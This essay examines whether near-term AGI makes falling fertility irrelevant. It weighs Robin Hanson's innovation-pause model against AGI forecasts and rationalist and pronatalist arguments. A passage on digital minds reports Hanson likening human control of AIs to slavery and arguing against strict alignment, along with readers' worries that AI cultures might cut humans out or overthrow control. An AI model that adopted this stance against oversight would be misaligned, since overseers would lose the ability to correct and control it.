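# Does near-term AGI make falling fertility moot? Robin Hanson, the rationalists and the pronatalists

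## Falling fertility and the claim that AGI makes it moot

Birth rates are falling in almost every country, and demographers expect the world's population to peak, probably within this century, and then shrink. Economists worry about older societies with fewer workers, fewer new ideas and, much further off, how many people there will be at all. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that the decline could bring innovation almost to a halt before machines can replace the missing people. Many rationalists, the community around LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and related blogs, reply that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come decades sooner and make the problem irrelevant. AGI, also called human-level AI, means AI that can do nearly all the work people do, including research.

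### Fertility, replacement and momentum

The total fertility rate, "fertility" for short, is an estimate of the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that the number of children women have actually had by age fifty is what matters in the long run, and that it will be decades before anyone knows that number for today's young women.

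The replacement rate is the fertility at which each generation is as large as the last. In rich countries it is about 2.1 rather than 2, because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers. In poorer countries more girls die young and some parents abort female foetuses, so the world's replacement rate is closer to 2.2, as Fernández-Villaverde argues in a passage Pielke quotes in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*. The difference of 0.1 matters because world fertility is now so close to the replacement rate.

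Population keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below replacement, an effect that demographers call momentum. Take a couple with one child and four living parents. The couple has not replaced itself, yet the birth takes the family from six people to seven, and the family shrinks only when the grandparents die. The same thing is happening to the world as a whole. The many women born in the 1980s and 1990s had their children in the 2010s, while most of the older generations were still alive. By Fernández-Villaverde's account the number of children on Earth has been going down since about 2012. Some countries have already used up their momentum: China's population has been shrinking for four years and Japan's for fifteen, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?*

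The United Nations puts world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 (IISD, *Global population to peak this century*). World Bank data in *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) show a peak of 5.3 in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023. In an August 2026 paper, Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judge that humanity is probably already below replacement, for the first time ever (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). The UN's central projection is that fertility will fall below replacement in two decades, as Aris (2026) notes in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

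The dates for peak population differ accordingly. The United Nations' newest revision, *World Population Prospects 2024*, put the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade before. Its central projection rises from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that decline would start in 2055. His paper with Norrick puts the peak at about 9 billion people around 2056, about thirty years earlier than the UN's and 1.3 billion lower. The US Census Bureau is much closer to the UN. It projects about 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to a Russian-language news report, Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026).

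The disagreement is narrower than those totals suggest, since Fernández-Villaverde's projection almost exactly matches the UN's own low-fertility scenario. It depends largely on whether countries with very low fertility recover. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the UN's projections with those of a neural network for 44 populations that had fewer than 1.5 children per woman in 2023. The UN projects that nine of them will climb back above 1.5 by 2038, while the network forecasts that none will. Recent birth counts support the lower projections. UN demographers had predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, and there were 230,000. Across 37 countries with recent data, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick count 1.65 million fewer births than the UN projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. This is decent evidence that the UN's central projection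 starts too high, but much weaker evidence about the 2060s, and the data are poor for parts of sub-Saharan Africa, where fertility is highest.

### Three harms and when they arrive

Populations are already ageing and labour is already short. Vesti.az reports a Census Bureau projection that the number of people over 65 will rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion by 2060. In Singapore, where fertility fell to 0.87 in 2025, 21% of people are over 65, and the government expects the citizen population to start shrinking by the early 2040s unless it takes new measures. Aris reports that it has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, and births have dropped below 30,000 for the first time. On a Hoover Institution podcast in 2024, Fernández-Villaverde described shrinking working-age populations as a headwind for every economy, including poor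 and middle-income ones. Fewer workers need not make people poorer, though. Total output can still grow if output per worker rises faster than employment falls, which is one reason automation comes up so early in this debate.

Slower innovation is a later effect of falling fertility. In *Making the Case for People*, a 2025 interview with Daniel Oppenheimer, the University of Texas at Austin economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, who wrote *After the Spike*, explain why. A child who swallows an antibiotic pill uses it up, but the formula remains for anyone to use or improve. Each discovery therefore benefits everybody, and a world with more people makes more discoveries. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Charles Jones concludes that when population growth is negative, the inputs to new ideas shrink and the stock of knowledge stagnates. If the number of people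 falls by 1% a year forever, all the years of human work still to come add up to only a hundred times the first year's.

This harm comes mostly after population peaks, because until then the world is still adding people, though older ones. Spears and Geruso themselves ask whether it would be better for population to be levelling off by the 22nd century or still falling. Hanson's forecast of an innovation pause, in which innovation nearly stops for perhaps centuries, is a much starker version of the same worry.

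The remaining harm, extinction or replacement by high-fertility groups, takes centuries. If fertility settles at 1.5 and the replacement rate is 2.1, each generation is 29% smaller than the one before. With thirty-year generations, the population halves about every 60 years and would take roughly 670 years to fall from 9 billion to 5 million, the figure Spears gives for the world population 10,000 years ago. Geruso and Spears (2023) raise this possibility with longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and tend to assume that it will contain an enormous number of people. *The Great Filter hypothesis* considers whether low fertility might be a "Great Filter", Hanson's term for whatever keeps life from spreading through the galaxy. Demographers have been less alarmed, and *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) points out that the low-fertility projections usually cited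 in support of extinction did not report any results ending in extinction.

Fertility need not stay low everywhere. A small group with large families, such as the Amish, could in principle outgrow everyone else. Spears doubts this will happen, because children do not reliably live as their parents did. Quebec's Catholics, for example, had six, eight or nine children each in the mid-20th century, but their birth rate has since fallen to match their neighbours'.

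### When AGI might come

Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters define its arrival differently. Three forecasts from 2026 cover most of that range. The earliest dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Scott Alexander listed his own odds in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The latest dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

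| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
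| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey of April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | If it comes before 2100: median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

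Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier, mainly because of one piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a chance of under 4% that an acceleration that large would occur by November. Their simpler extrapolations now mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These dates depend heavily on an estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. The forecast also assumes that nobody slows down on purpose, although the same post calls for an industry-wide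 pause.

METR's evaluations of publicly available models also support this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Alexander separates the arrival of AGI from its spread. He gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of all knowledge work. Together, his middle guesses for arrival and spread put the second milestone in the mid-2040s, about a decade before Fernández-Villaverde's population peak. Alexander wrote before the November update and said he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's timelines, which were longer then, so his dates may already be outdated.

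The panel's medians assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by that 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The odds of AGI arriving before a population peak in the 2050s are therefore close to even, and it is likely to arrive before the peak the UN projects in the 2080s. However, the panel's forecasts may well be too late. Its experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

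None of these milestones requires AI to do physical work. A system that met the panel's definition could replace many missing desk-based scientists and still be unable to lift a patient out of bed.

### The argument in three premises

The mootness argument, which Alexander made in a 2022 essay, needs three premises:

1. AGI arrives before population decline does serious harm.
2. Once here, AGI either removes the harm or ends the human future, so that the harm no longer matters.
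3. Acting on fertility now is worth too little in the cases where AGI comes late.

The last one is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it. Alexander himself gives a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045, and a 25% risk of serious harm is ordinarily a reason to act.

Hanson is the main critic of the claim that AGI will come in time. He thinks human-level AI may well arrive after the innovation pause. The deadline also depends on the harm. AGI is already too late to prevent Singapore's ageing, but low fertility would take centuries to cause extinction.

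The economist Scott Sumner comes close to the mootness view in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*. He describes AI as an event horizon beyond which nobody can forecast fertility or any other social trend. Even without superintelligence, he imagines robots doing almost all the work and everyone living like a billionaire, and he has no idea whether people that rich would have more children or fewer. He also notes that some of the experts who reject the rosy forecasts expect human extinction. Spears and Geruso were not discussing AI in the interview, but their view that good lives have value in themselves gives a reason to resist the mootness argument, since a machine that does a missing person's work does not live that person's life. The pronatalists Malcolm and Simone Collins and Elon Musk expect powerful AI but still campaign for higher birth rates, so they cannot fully accept the argument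 either.

Hanson wants people to take falling fertility seriously now. Sumner, writing about public debt, would not base fiscal policy on the expectation of fabulous riches from AI, which he compares to expecting to win the lottery. The same caution would apply to births. Geruso gives some support to the case against acting now, for reasons that don't involve AI. He told Oppenheimer that low fertility is "not a crisis", since population will grow for a few more decades, and that baby bonuses, tax credits and subsidised childcare have had very small effects on birth rates where researchers can measure any.

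## Why Robin Hanson thinks population decline may come before human-level AI

Like the rationalists, Hanson expects machines to run the world eventually and thinks human-level AI would solve the population problem. But he doubts that it will arrive in time, and he explained why in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

Hanson argues that the world innovates at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy. Firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation in other ways, without much success, so he expects this relation to last. Falling fertility will make population peak in about thirty years, and the economy will then shrink too. Innovation will fall in proportion and "grind to a halt", and it will not restart until well after fertility rises again, plausibly many centuries later. Cheap human-level AI could prevent this pause by replacing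 the missing people, but only if it comes before the economy has shrunk too far.

### How much innovation is left

To estimate how much innovation the world can still expect, Hanson assumes that the economy keeps growing exponentially until one day it switches to shrinking exponentially forever. He then compares two economies that start out the same size, one doubling every D years and the other halving every H years. If both start with an output of 1 a year, the growing economy produces a total of (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) over T years. The shrinking one produces H/ln 2 over all future time, which is a finite amount. The two totals are equal when 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and so:

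T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

An endless decline therefore brings only as much innovation in total as T more years of growth would have. If the economy halves as fast as it used to double, the innovation still to come equals what one more doubling time of growth would have produced.

Hanson measures the result in year-equivalents. A year-equivalent is the innovation that one year would bring if the economy kept growing at its past rate. For D he uses 23.9 years, the average doubling time since 1980. He calculates H from fertility, assuming 30-year generations, and adds the 30 years before the switch.

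| Fertility, as Hanson gives it | Halving time (H) | Year-equivalents after the switch | Total from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 | 92 |

The halving time in the last row should be about 93 years, not 120. With a replacement rate of 2.1, fertility of 1.68 makes each generation 20% smaller than the one before, which gives the 93-year figure and a total of 85 year-equivalents. A halving time of 120 years needs fertility of about 1.77. The other two rows are consistent with a replacement rate of 2.1.

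The doubling time has little effect on the result. Hanson notes that it averages 20 years if one starts from 1961, and using that figure lowers the middle row only from 73 to 70. The date of the peak matters much more, because each year of delay adds a full year-equivalent. If population peaks in the mid-2080s, as the UN projects, the middle row rises to just over 100. Hanson's conclusion that the world should expect "no more than a century's worth" of further innovation therefore depends on an early peak, which recent birth counts favour.

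He also uses population as a stand-in for the economy, though he admits the two may diverge. The economy might shrink more slowly than population at first, while innovation is still raising output per person, and faster later, as the world loses economies of scale.

### When the budget becomes a deadline

Most of the innovation during a population decline comes early, so the delay to AI depends heavily on how much work remains to build it. The table below applies Hanson's model with a halving time of 60 years.

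| Year-equivalents that human-level AI still needs | Calendar years until it arrives |
|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | The same number |
| 40 | 42 |
| 50 | 63 |
| 60 | 100 |
| 70 | 208 |
| 74 or more | Never, unless growth resumes |

If AGI is ten or twenty years away at the usual pace, it arrives before population peaks and the innovation pause never happens. Hanson's limit on remaining progress is a deadline for AI only if AI needs most of a century's progress. Extra work causes much longer delays near that limit. Ten more years' worth of work at the usual pace would delay AI by 12 calendar years if it would otherwise have needed 30 years' worth, and by 108 if it would have needed 60. Hanson complains that policies to deliberately slow AI make the deadline harder to meet, and his complaint is strongest when AI is close to the limit.

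### Why he expects AI to take so long

Hanson has long thought human-level AI is far off. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. His main reason was that innovation mostly consists of many small steps. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 follow a fairly smooth curve, and the most cited papers in any academic field receive only a modest share of its citations. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a larger step than usual, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He argued that if researchers had come only about halfway in that time, they were very unlikely to finish in the next five years.

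He also distrusted AI researchers' forecasts, which tended to put human-level AI 40 or 50 years away. In one survey, researchers' estimates of when most people would lose their jobs were about twice as far away as their estimates of when computers would be able to do almost everything. Hanson thought the two answers should be close, since employers would soon use computers that could do everything more cheaply.

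Later, when GPT-3 was still making news, Hanson put his median date at roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*. He was "pretty sure" that it would not happen within thirty years and offered to bet on it. His evidence this time was that the world pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI, and that AI's share had been rising very slowly. A date around 2150 is later than the deadline in every row of his table.

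In his most recent interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* (2026), Hanson says excitement about AI has surged roughly every 30 years for over a century, and he doesn't think the current surge is the last. He expects it to triple the size of the software industry, an effect as large as the internet's or somewhat larger. He considers this normal progress, because the world needs an innovation that large every 20 years just to keep doubling its output. He says full human-level AI could arrive this time, "but my bet is no," and that another boom in 30 years might bring it.

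That gives human-level AI a better chance of arriving before population decline than his median estimate of 2150 did. A boom 30 years from now would coincide with the population peak he projects, so any human-level AI it produced would arrive before innovation had slowed much.

The record of past booms is also weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. In 2019 he listed three, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate odds from a short record, gives the next boom a one-in-five chance of success after three failures. That makes success unlikely but still possible, and the estimate uses no information about current systems.

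Another part of his 2019 case is now out of date. He said he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience in AI thought the field was close to human-level AI. Today people inside the leading AI companies routinely forecast enormous changes within a decade, and many of the AGI forecasts described earlier fall well before 2050. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year.

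The economists Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI's abilities, yet they expect growth of only 4 to 5% over the next 10 to 15 years. Jones (2026) suggests in *AI与我们的经济未来* that growth might lag so far behind because the tasks that only people can do are the economy's weak links. They limit output even when machines do everything else superbly, so the full effect of AI could take decades. This supports Hanson's view that AI will change the economy gradually. It also makes his payment test a poor early warning, because most of the money would keep going to the people doing the remaining tasks until AI could do nearly all of them.

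### Does innovation really shrink with the economy?

Charles Jones's 2022 paper *The End of Economic Growth?* contains the best-known model behind Hanson's worry. In its simplest version, knowledge grows each year by a percentage proportional to the number of people. Knowledge therefore stagnates as the population shrinks, which supports Hanson's central claim that only a limited amount of innovation is left.

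The limit is much higher in this version, however. A population that halves every 60 years shrinks by about 1.15% a year, which leaves 87 year-equivalents after the peak, twice Hanson's 43. The total from now would be 117 rather than 73. The difference is that people in Jones's simplest version build on what is already known, so each contributes more as knowledge accumulates, whereas Hanson assumes that a given amount of output always produces the same amount of innovation. Jones also has a version in which ideas get harder to find. If the added difficulty exactly cancels the benefit of building on earlier knowledge, the result is Hanson's formula. If it outweighs the benefit, even less innovation remains.

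History better fits the versions in which ideas get harder to find. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones points out, while the world's population has grown about sixfold. In the simplest version, the larger population should have made output per person grow faster.

Scott Alexander objects that the century from 1820 to 1920 was highly innovative even though the world had only one to two billion people. A population that peaked at 9 billion and then halved every 60 years would take about 135 years to fall to its 1920 level. The same century is also awkward for Hanson because, if innovation is strictly proportional to output, the last 24 years must have brought far more of it than the whole century that produced railways, the telephone and electric light. One reply is that inventors then had easier discoveries left to make, so the same number of people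 would achieve less in future. I think that reply is right, but it defends Jones's model better than Hanson's exact formula.

Readers of *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* raised other doubts. One thinks that innovation has mostly driven population rather than the reverse, and that with much better institutions even a world with a tenth as many people would innovate more. Hanson replies that governments and firms have already tried hard to improve institutions for innovation and mostly failed. Neither offers measurements. Another reader asks why innovation per year should matter, since half as many people with half as much innovation would still get the same amount of progress per year of human life. That is a fair challenge to how much a pause would matter in itself, but it doesn't help anyone counting on AI arriving by a certain date.

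### Who inherits a shrinking world

Hanson does not expect the decline to end in extinction. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords* he predicts that groups like the Amish will outgrow everyone else unless full AGI or an end to ageing comes first. Spears doubts they will. The Amish have doubled every two decades for over a century. At that rate, a group of 400,000, about the number of Amish in North America today, would pass a billion in about 225 years. In the 2026 interview Hanson also cites the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. He compares such groups to the Christians who, in his account, outbred the rest of the Roman Empire.

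Hanson thinks it matters most that these groups keep outsiders' culture at a distance. Whole nations with different cultures still converged on small families, so a group persuaded to want more children would also have to be able to resist outside influence for generations. Its rejection of modern technology would hurt it less in an age of little innovation, but the group might also abandon democracy, gender equality and open inquiry. Hanson therefore suggests working out now which parts of today's knowledge such groups might value, and putting that knowledge in a form they would want to keep.

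A reader replied that small rural communities cannot grow to 300 million people because they would run out of affordable land and have to move to cities, where contact with mainstream culture would lower their fertility. Hanson grants that such groups face obstacles and that some will assimilate, but he sees no likelier successors and expects extinction if they all fail. His long-range forecast is weakest here, since it depends on a few exceptional communities staying exceptional while they grow more than a thousandfold.

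### Low fertility as a symptom

Hanson has since come to see low fertility as one result of a deeper problem, which he calls cultural drift. He presented the idea at the Manifest conference in 2024 and warned that "there's going to be hell to pay", according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*.

Hanson tells Info-Tech that natural selection keeps a culture's norms and values suited to its circumstances only if there are many cultures, badly adapted ones die out, circumstances change slowly, and cultures don't change too much at random. Three centuries ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Famine, disease and war destroyed the badly adapted ones, the world economy took a thousand years to double, and people tried hard not to change. Since then those cultures have merged into nations, and elites now share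 something close to a single world culture. Peace and wealth protect it from its mistakes, the economy doubles every 20 years, and people admire those who change social norms. Hanson concludes that values now drift away from what would keep a culture going. His clearest example is a population that shrinks in a time of peace, plenty and health.

Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that modern life makes it easier to have no children and more expensive to have a third. The two accounts are compatible, since these incentives can explain why people have fewer children, while Hanson asks why cultures that respond to them by shrinking are not losing out to others. The timing is a little awkward for Hanson's theory, because by his own account fertility has been falling for about 250 years,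 so the fall began when most of those separate cultures still existed. He also admits that other signs of drift are harder to be sure about, so his theory relies heavily on the trend it is meant to explain.

### Would digital minds drift too?

If low fertility is only a symptom of cultural drift, AI might fix it without stopping the drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson says that human-level AIs or brain emulations (ems), which are working computer copies of particular human brains, would solve the population problem if they could fully substitute for people. Owners could make as many as the economy would support. But digital minds modeled on humans would also get their values from a shared culture, and those values could drift in the same way.

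Hanson thinks selection among digital minds would probably be much harsher. Because owners could copy them faster than the economy could grow, wages would fall to subsistence level, and groups with bad habits could again die of poverty, disease or war. The effect on cultural variety is less clear. Cheap travel and communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but groups might handle the transition from humans differently.

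Hanson later wrote in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* that he had become "a bit more optimistic", provided that human-level AI or ems arrive before today's civilisation falls. Most people refuse to let markets run governments or the raising of children, but they seem more willing to let markets run the world of AIs. Competition for profit could then weed out badly adapted AI cultures. In *The End Of Culture* he also considers a remedy that need not wait for AI, which is to steer culture deliberately instead of leaving it to accidental variation and selection.

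Because of this hope, Hanson sees a drawback in strict AI alignment. Many AI safety researchers want AIs to hold human values and stay under human control. In Hanson's view, laws that tied AIs to human culture would stop them from forming cultures of their own, so competition would have nothing to select and humans and AIs would keep drifting together. He compares such control to slavery and warns that it could end badly for humans if the AIs ever overthrew it. He also worries that people who loved AIs too much might shield them from competition.

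One reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be "to cut us out of the loop altogether". Another pointed out that an AI culture can be profitable without helping humans survive or reproduce. Rich capitalist societies already have low birth rates.

Hanson has a partial answer, which he gave to Info-Tech in a different context. Workers today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because anyone who joined in would have to wonder who was next. If AIs shared humans' laws, property rights and financial system, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone. This offers real protection, but only as long as AIs need those shared institutions. The harsh competition that Hanson wants as a cure for drift would also favour any AI culture that found a safe way to do without them.

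Hanson accepts that risk more easily than most people do, because he regards AIs as humanity's descendants rather than its rivals. He would see a huge and thriving civilisation of digital minds as a continuation of humanity's line, even if few humans were left.

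## The reply that AGI comes first, and how pronatalists answer it

Rationalists can accept Hanson's view that fewer people means less innovation and still dismiss the fertility problem if they expect AGI to arrive first. The best-known version of this reply is Scott Alexander's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, published in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Most of the essay addresses the usual worries without discussing AI. Alexander calls the fear of extinction "100% false" and grants that ageing will make life worse in some countries, mainly by pushing up the retirement age. He then concedes that this may sound half-hearted and gives his real argument, that "2100 is not a real year."

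He means that a technological singularity will probably come before 2100, if nothing kills everyone first. He uses the term for a point where things change so much that it isn't worth speculating about what follows. He expects AI to bring it about or, failing that, genetic engineering for intelligence. He gives a 5 to 10% chance that the world misses both, and doesn't think much about that possibility.

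Alexander also says people have to choose between fearing a labour shortage and fearing mass unemployment from automation. But they can consistently fear both, because the shortage could come in the 2030s and the unemployment in the 2050s, or both could come at once in different jobs. AI that replaces accountants leaves nursing homes as short of staff as before, at least until robots or former accountants take the work. His point does hold against anyone who expects AGI by mid-century and still worries about a labour shortage in 2100.

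On innovation, Alexander's rough reading of the research is that science needs about ten times as many researchers every century to keep up its pace, so with no population growth it would be about ten times slower by 2100. If the population also fell by 30%, innovation would drop to 7% of today's level instead of 10%, a difference he finds hard to worry about. But a drop to 10% is already most of the way to Hanson's innovation pause, so Alexander's answer is reassuring only if AI takes over the research.

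Some of Alexander's population figures now look outdated. He expected world population to peak a little after 2100, later than either the UN or Fernández-Villaverde now projects. His figure of 800 million people in China by 2100 also looks too high. In *Let's save the human species!* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde's calculation that China's 7.92 million births in 2025, if repeated every year, would eventually support only about 625 million people. These revisions may bring the start of the decline forward by more than 40 years, which would leave less time for AGI to arrive first, but they don't refute the AI argument.

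### The argument on LessWrong and in Mowshowitz's roundups

On LessWrong, the argument often considers two outcomes. If AI kills everyone, birth rates no longer matter. If it goes well, AI does the work that missing workers would have done and perhaps makes children much easier to have and raise, with robot nannies or artificial wombs. In a reply to the pronatalist Malcolm Collins in *Malcolm Collins's Shortform*, one reader concludes that falling fertility is only worth worrying about if AI is delayed.

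Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long roundups of fertility news, takes the problem more seriously but mostly agrees about AI. In *Fertility Roundup 5* he finds it "so weird, in the age of AI" to read that falling fertility is the century's greatest challenge. He criticises the UN and the US Social Security Administration for predicting, without evidence, that birth rates will recover. He thinks their budget forecasts will probably turn out fine anyway, or AI will make them irrelevant, but he calls that a coincidence.

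Mowshowitz also considers AI that is economically powerful but doesn't transform the world. In *Fertility Roundup 2* he notes that American families reach replacement fertility at incomes of around $500,000. He suggests that such AI could make that level of wealth common, especially if a shrinking population made housing cheaper. But he blames low fertility largely on rising expectations of what a family needs, and those could rise along with incomes, so it is doubtful that the added wealth would bring fertility back to replacement.

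### Will AGI arrive in time?

Hanson expects the world's population to start shrinking in about thirty years, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's relatively cautious panel gives median dates for AGI a little before then.

The panel was mainly forecasting non-physical work, though, and Hanson ties innovation to the size of the whole economy. In his model a missing plumber matters as well as a missing physicist, so preventing the pause takes cheap substitutes for both. Still, his arithmetic leaves a good deal of time to develop robots. With a halving time of 60 years, the world has 73 year-equivalents of innovation left. If AI could do all desk work by 2050, about 24 of them would be used up by then, leaving 49 for robotics even without any help from the AI. A commenter in *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper depopulation* expects AI to take over much of innovation even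 if AGI never comes, which would extend the deadline.

Ageing might also delay AGI itself. *Dueling Lines*, an essay on the discussion forum The Motte, presents the two trends as a race. It discusses *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that AGI could arrive around 2027. His forecast requires hundreds of millions of new chips and much more electricity. The geopolitical writer Peter Zeihan predicts that ageing will break up the global economy that makes such things possible. *Dueling Lines* argues that no country will be able to build AGI if the break-up comes first, but that if AGI comes first, it will do enough of the work to prevent the break-up. The essay also criticises AGI forecasters for almost never including population in their models.

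On current timelines, they can probably leave it out safely. Everyone who will be old enough to work in a chip factory in 2040 is already alive. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, both have fertility below 1 child per woman. But a workforce that shrank by 1.5% a year would lose only 14% in a decade, and chipmakers can outbid other employers for staff. A war could cut off the supply of chips much faster.

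The race becomes more serious if AGI takes until the 2060s or later. By then most chipmaking countries would have shrinking populations, and their older workforces may be less productive. Smith cites a 2018 study by Ozimek and colleagues, who found lower productivity in American states and industries with older workers.

A long pause in AI development could have the same effect as late AGI. Suppose AGI is 20 years away at the usual pace, governments halt AI research today, and the economy follows Hanson's model with a 60-year halving time. If the halt lasts a century, the remaining work takes about 30 years instead of 20, because the economy is by then about as large as today's but shrinking. The work becomes impossible only after a halt of about two centuries. This assumes that people keep the necessary knowledge and factories, which may be optimistic. A pause of several decades probably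 wouldn't rule out AGI for good, but the world would have to go through ageing and the start of population decline without it. Anyone who wants a pause that long therefore can't dismiss falling fertility by saying that AGI is near.

### Is it worth hedging?

AGI could also be late without anyone delaying it, and extra births now might insure against that. But a child born in 2028 won't turn 22 until 2050, so births encouraged today help the workforce only if AGI comes later than that. Alexander's 2026 forecast leaves a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045, so the chance that the economy will still need that child's labour is less than 25%. The panel's forecasts imply a chance of about 60%.

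If the chance that the economy will need the extra workers is 25%, the insurance costs four times as much per needed worker as it would if the need were certain. Smith quotes the demographer Lyman Stone's estimate that raising American fertility from 1.71 to 2.07 would take an extra child benefit of about $5,300 a year for 18 years, or $95,000 per child. Parents who would have had children anyway would also collect it, so each additional child would cost about $550,000. Each needed worker would then cost at least $2.2 million on Alexander's odds and about $900,000 on the panel's. Stone's estimates of the benefit required range from about half of the $5,300 to more than four times as much, and American fertility has since fallen to 1.62.

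Smith proposes a research centre with $5 billion to $10 billion to run randomised trials of ways to raise fertility, which would cost much less than a national baby bonus. At Stone's central estimate, $10 billion spent on benefits would produce only about 18,000 extra births. If the trials found a policy that worked even modestly better, they would soon pay for themselves.

People who want to act now argue that low fertility gets harder to reverse over time. According to *Why low fertility rates are a positive feedback loop*, young people in an ageing society gain status more slowly, so they set up households later and are more likely to have fewer children than they wanted. In *Debate*, a 2025 discussion of depopulation on the EA Forum, one participant argues that as parents become rarer, they lose political influence and policy becomes less friendly to families.

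The record supports the worry about waiting, but it doesn't favour existing policies. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find no rebound in places where lifetime births per woman have fallen low. They also find that policies to encourage births can greatly change annual fertility figures without much changing lifetime births. Sumner makes a similar point about China. The birth rate there rose after the one-child policy began in 1980 and stayed above its 1980 level until 1993. Births plunged within a few years of the policy's end.

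This is a better argument for research now than for large subsidies now. If trials take ten years and a successful policy takes another ten to work, a programme that starts in 2026 produces its first extra children around 2046, and they turn 22 in 2068. Starting in 2046 would push that back to 2088. Starting now would waste a few billion dollars on research if AGI arrives soon, but the twenty years gained could matter a great deal if it doesn't.

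Some participants in *Debate* still give fertility a low priority. One would like more public money to go to it, but without taking any from work on AI risk, animal welfare or global poverty. Another expects depopulation to be fairly easy to deal with by 2100, if it becomes a problem at all. The Geruso and Spears findings make that second view look optimistic, unless a technology changes how people have children.

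### What AGI might leave unsolved

Even if AGI arrives in time, it might not raise birth rates. Sumner won't guess which way fertility would go, but he describes two extremes. People might have so much to entertain them that they have even fewer children. Or technology might make raising children so cheap and enjoyable that large families become the centre of life for people who no longer have jobs. AI could also affect births well before AGI. The economist Alícia Adsera argues that it already affects whether, when and with whom people have children, and that over the next two decades it will often widen fertility gaps between groups.

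Smith rejects the robot answer as one of the things people tell themselves to cope. He says it would be foolish to rely on AI because nobody knows whether it will be able to do everything well. If it did replace all human workers, he expects an upheaval that might be worse than the Industrial Revolution and could create a dispossessed underclass almost overnight. Competition from machines could also make land, water and electricity so expensive that people couldn't survive without large-scale redistribution.

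His point about uncertainty is a good reason to hedge, though it is somewhat weaker now than when he wrote in January 2026, because several forecasters have moved their dates much earlier. The danger of upheaval gives people a reason to fear AGI, but extra workers would not help a society that had no work for them.

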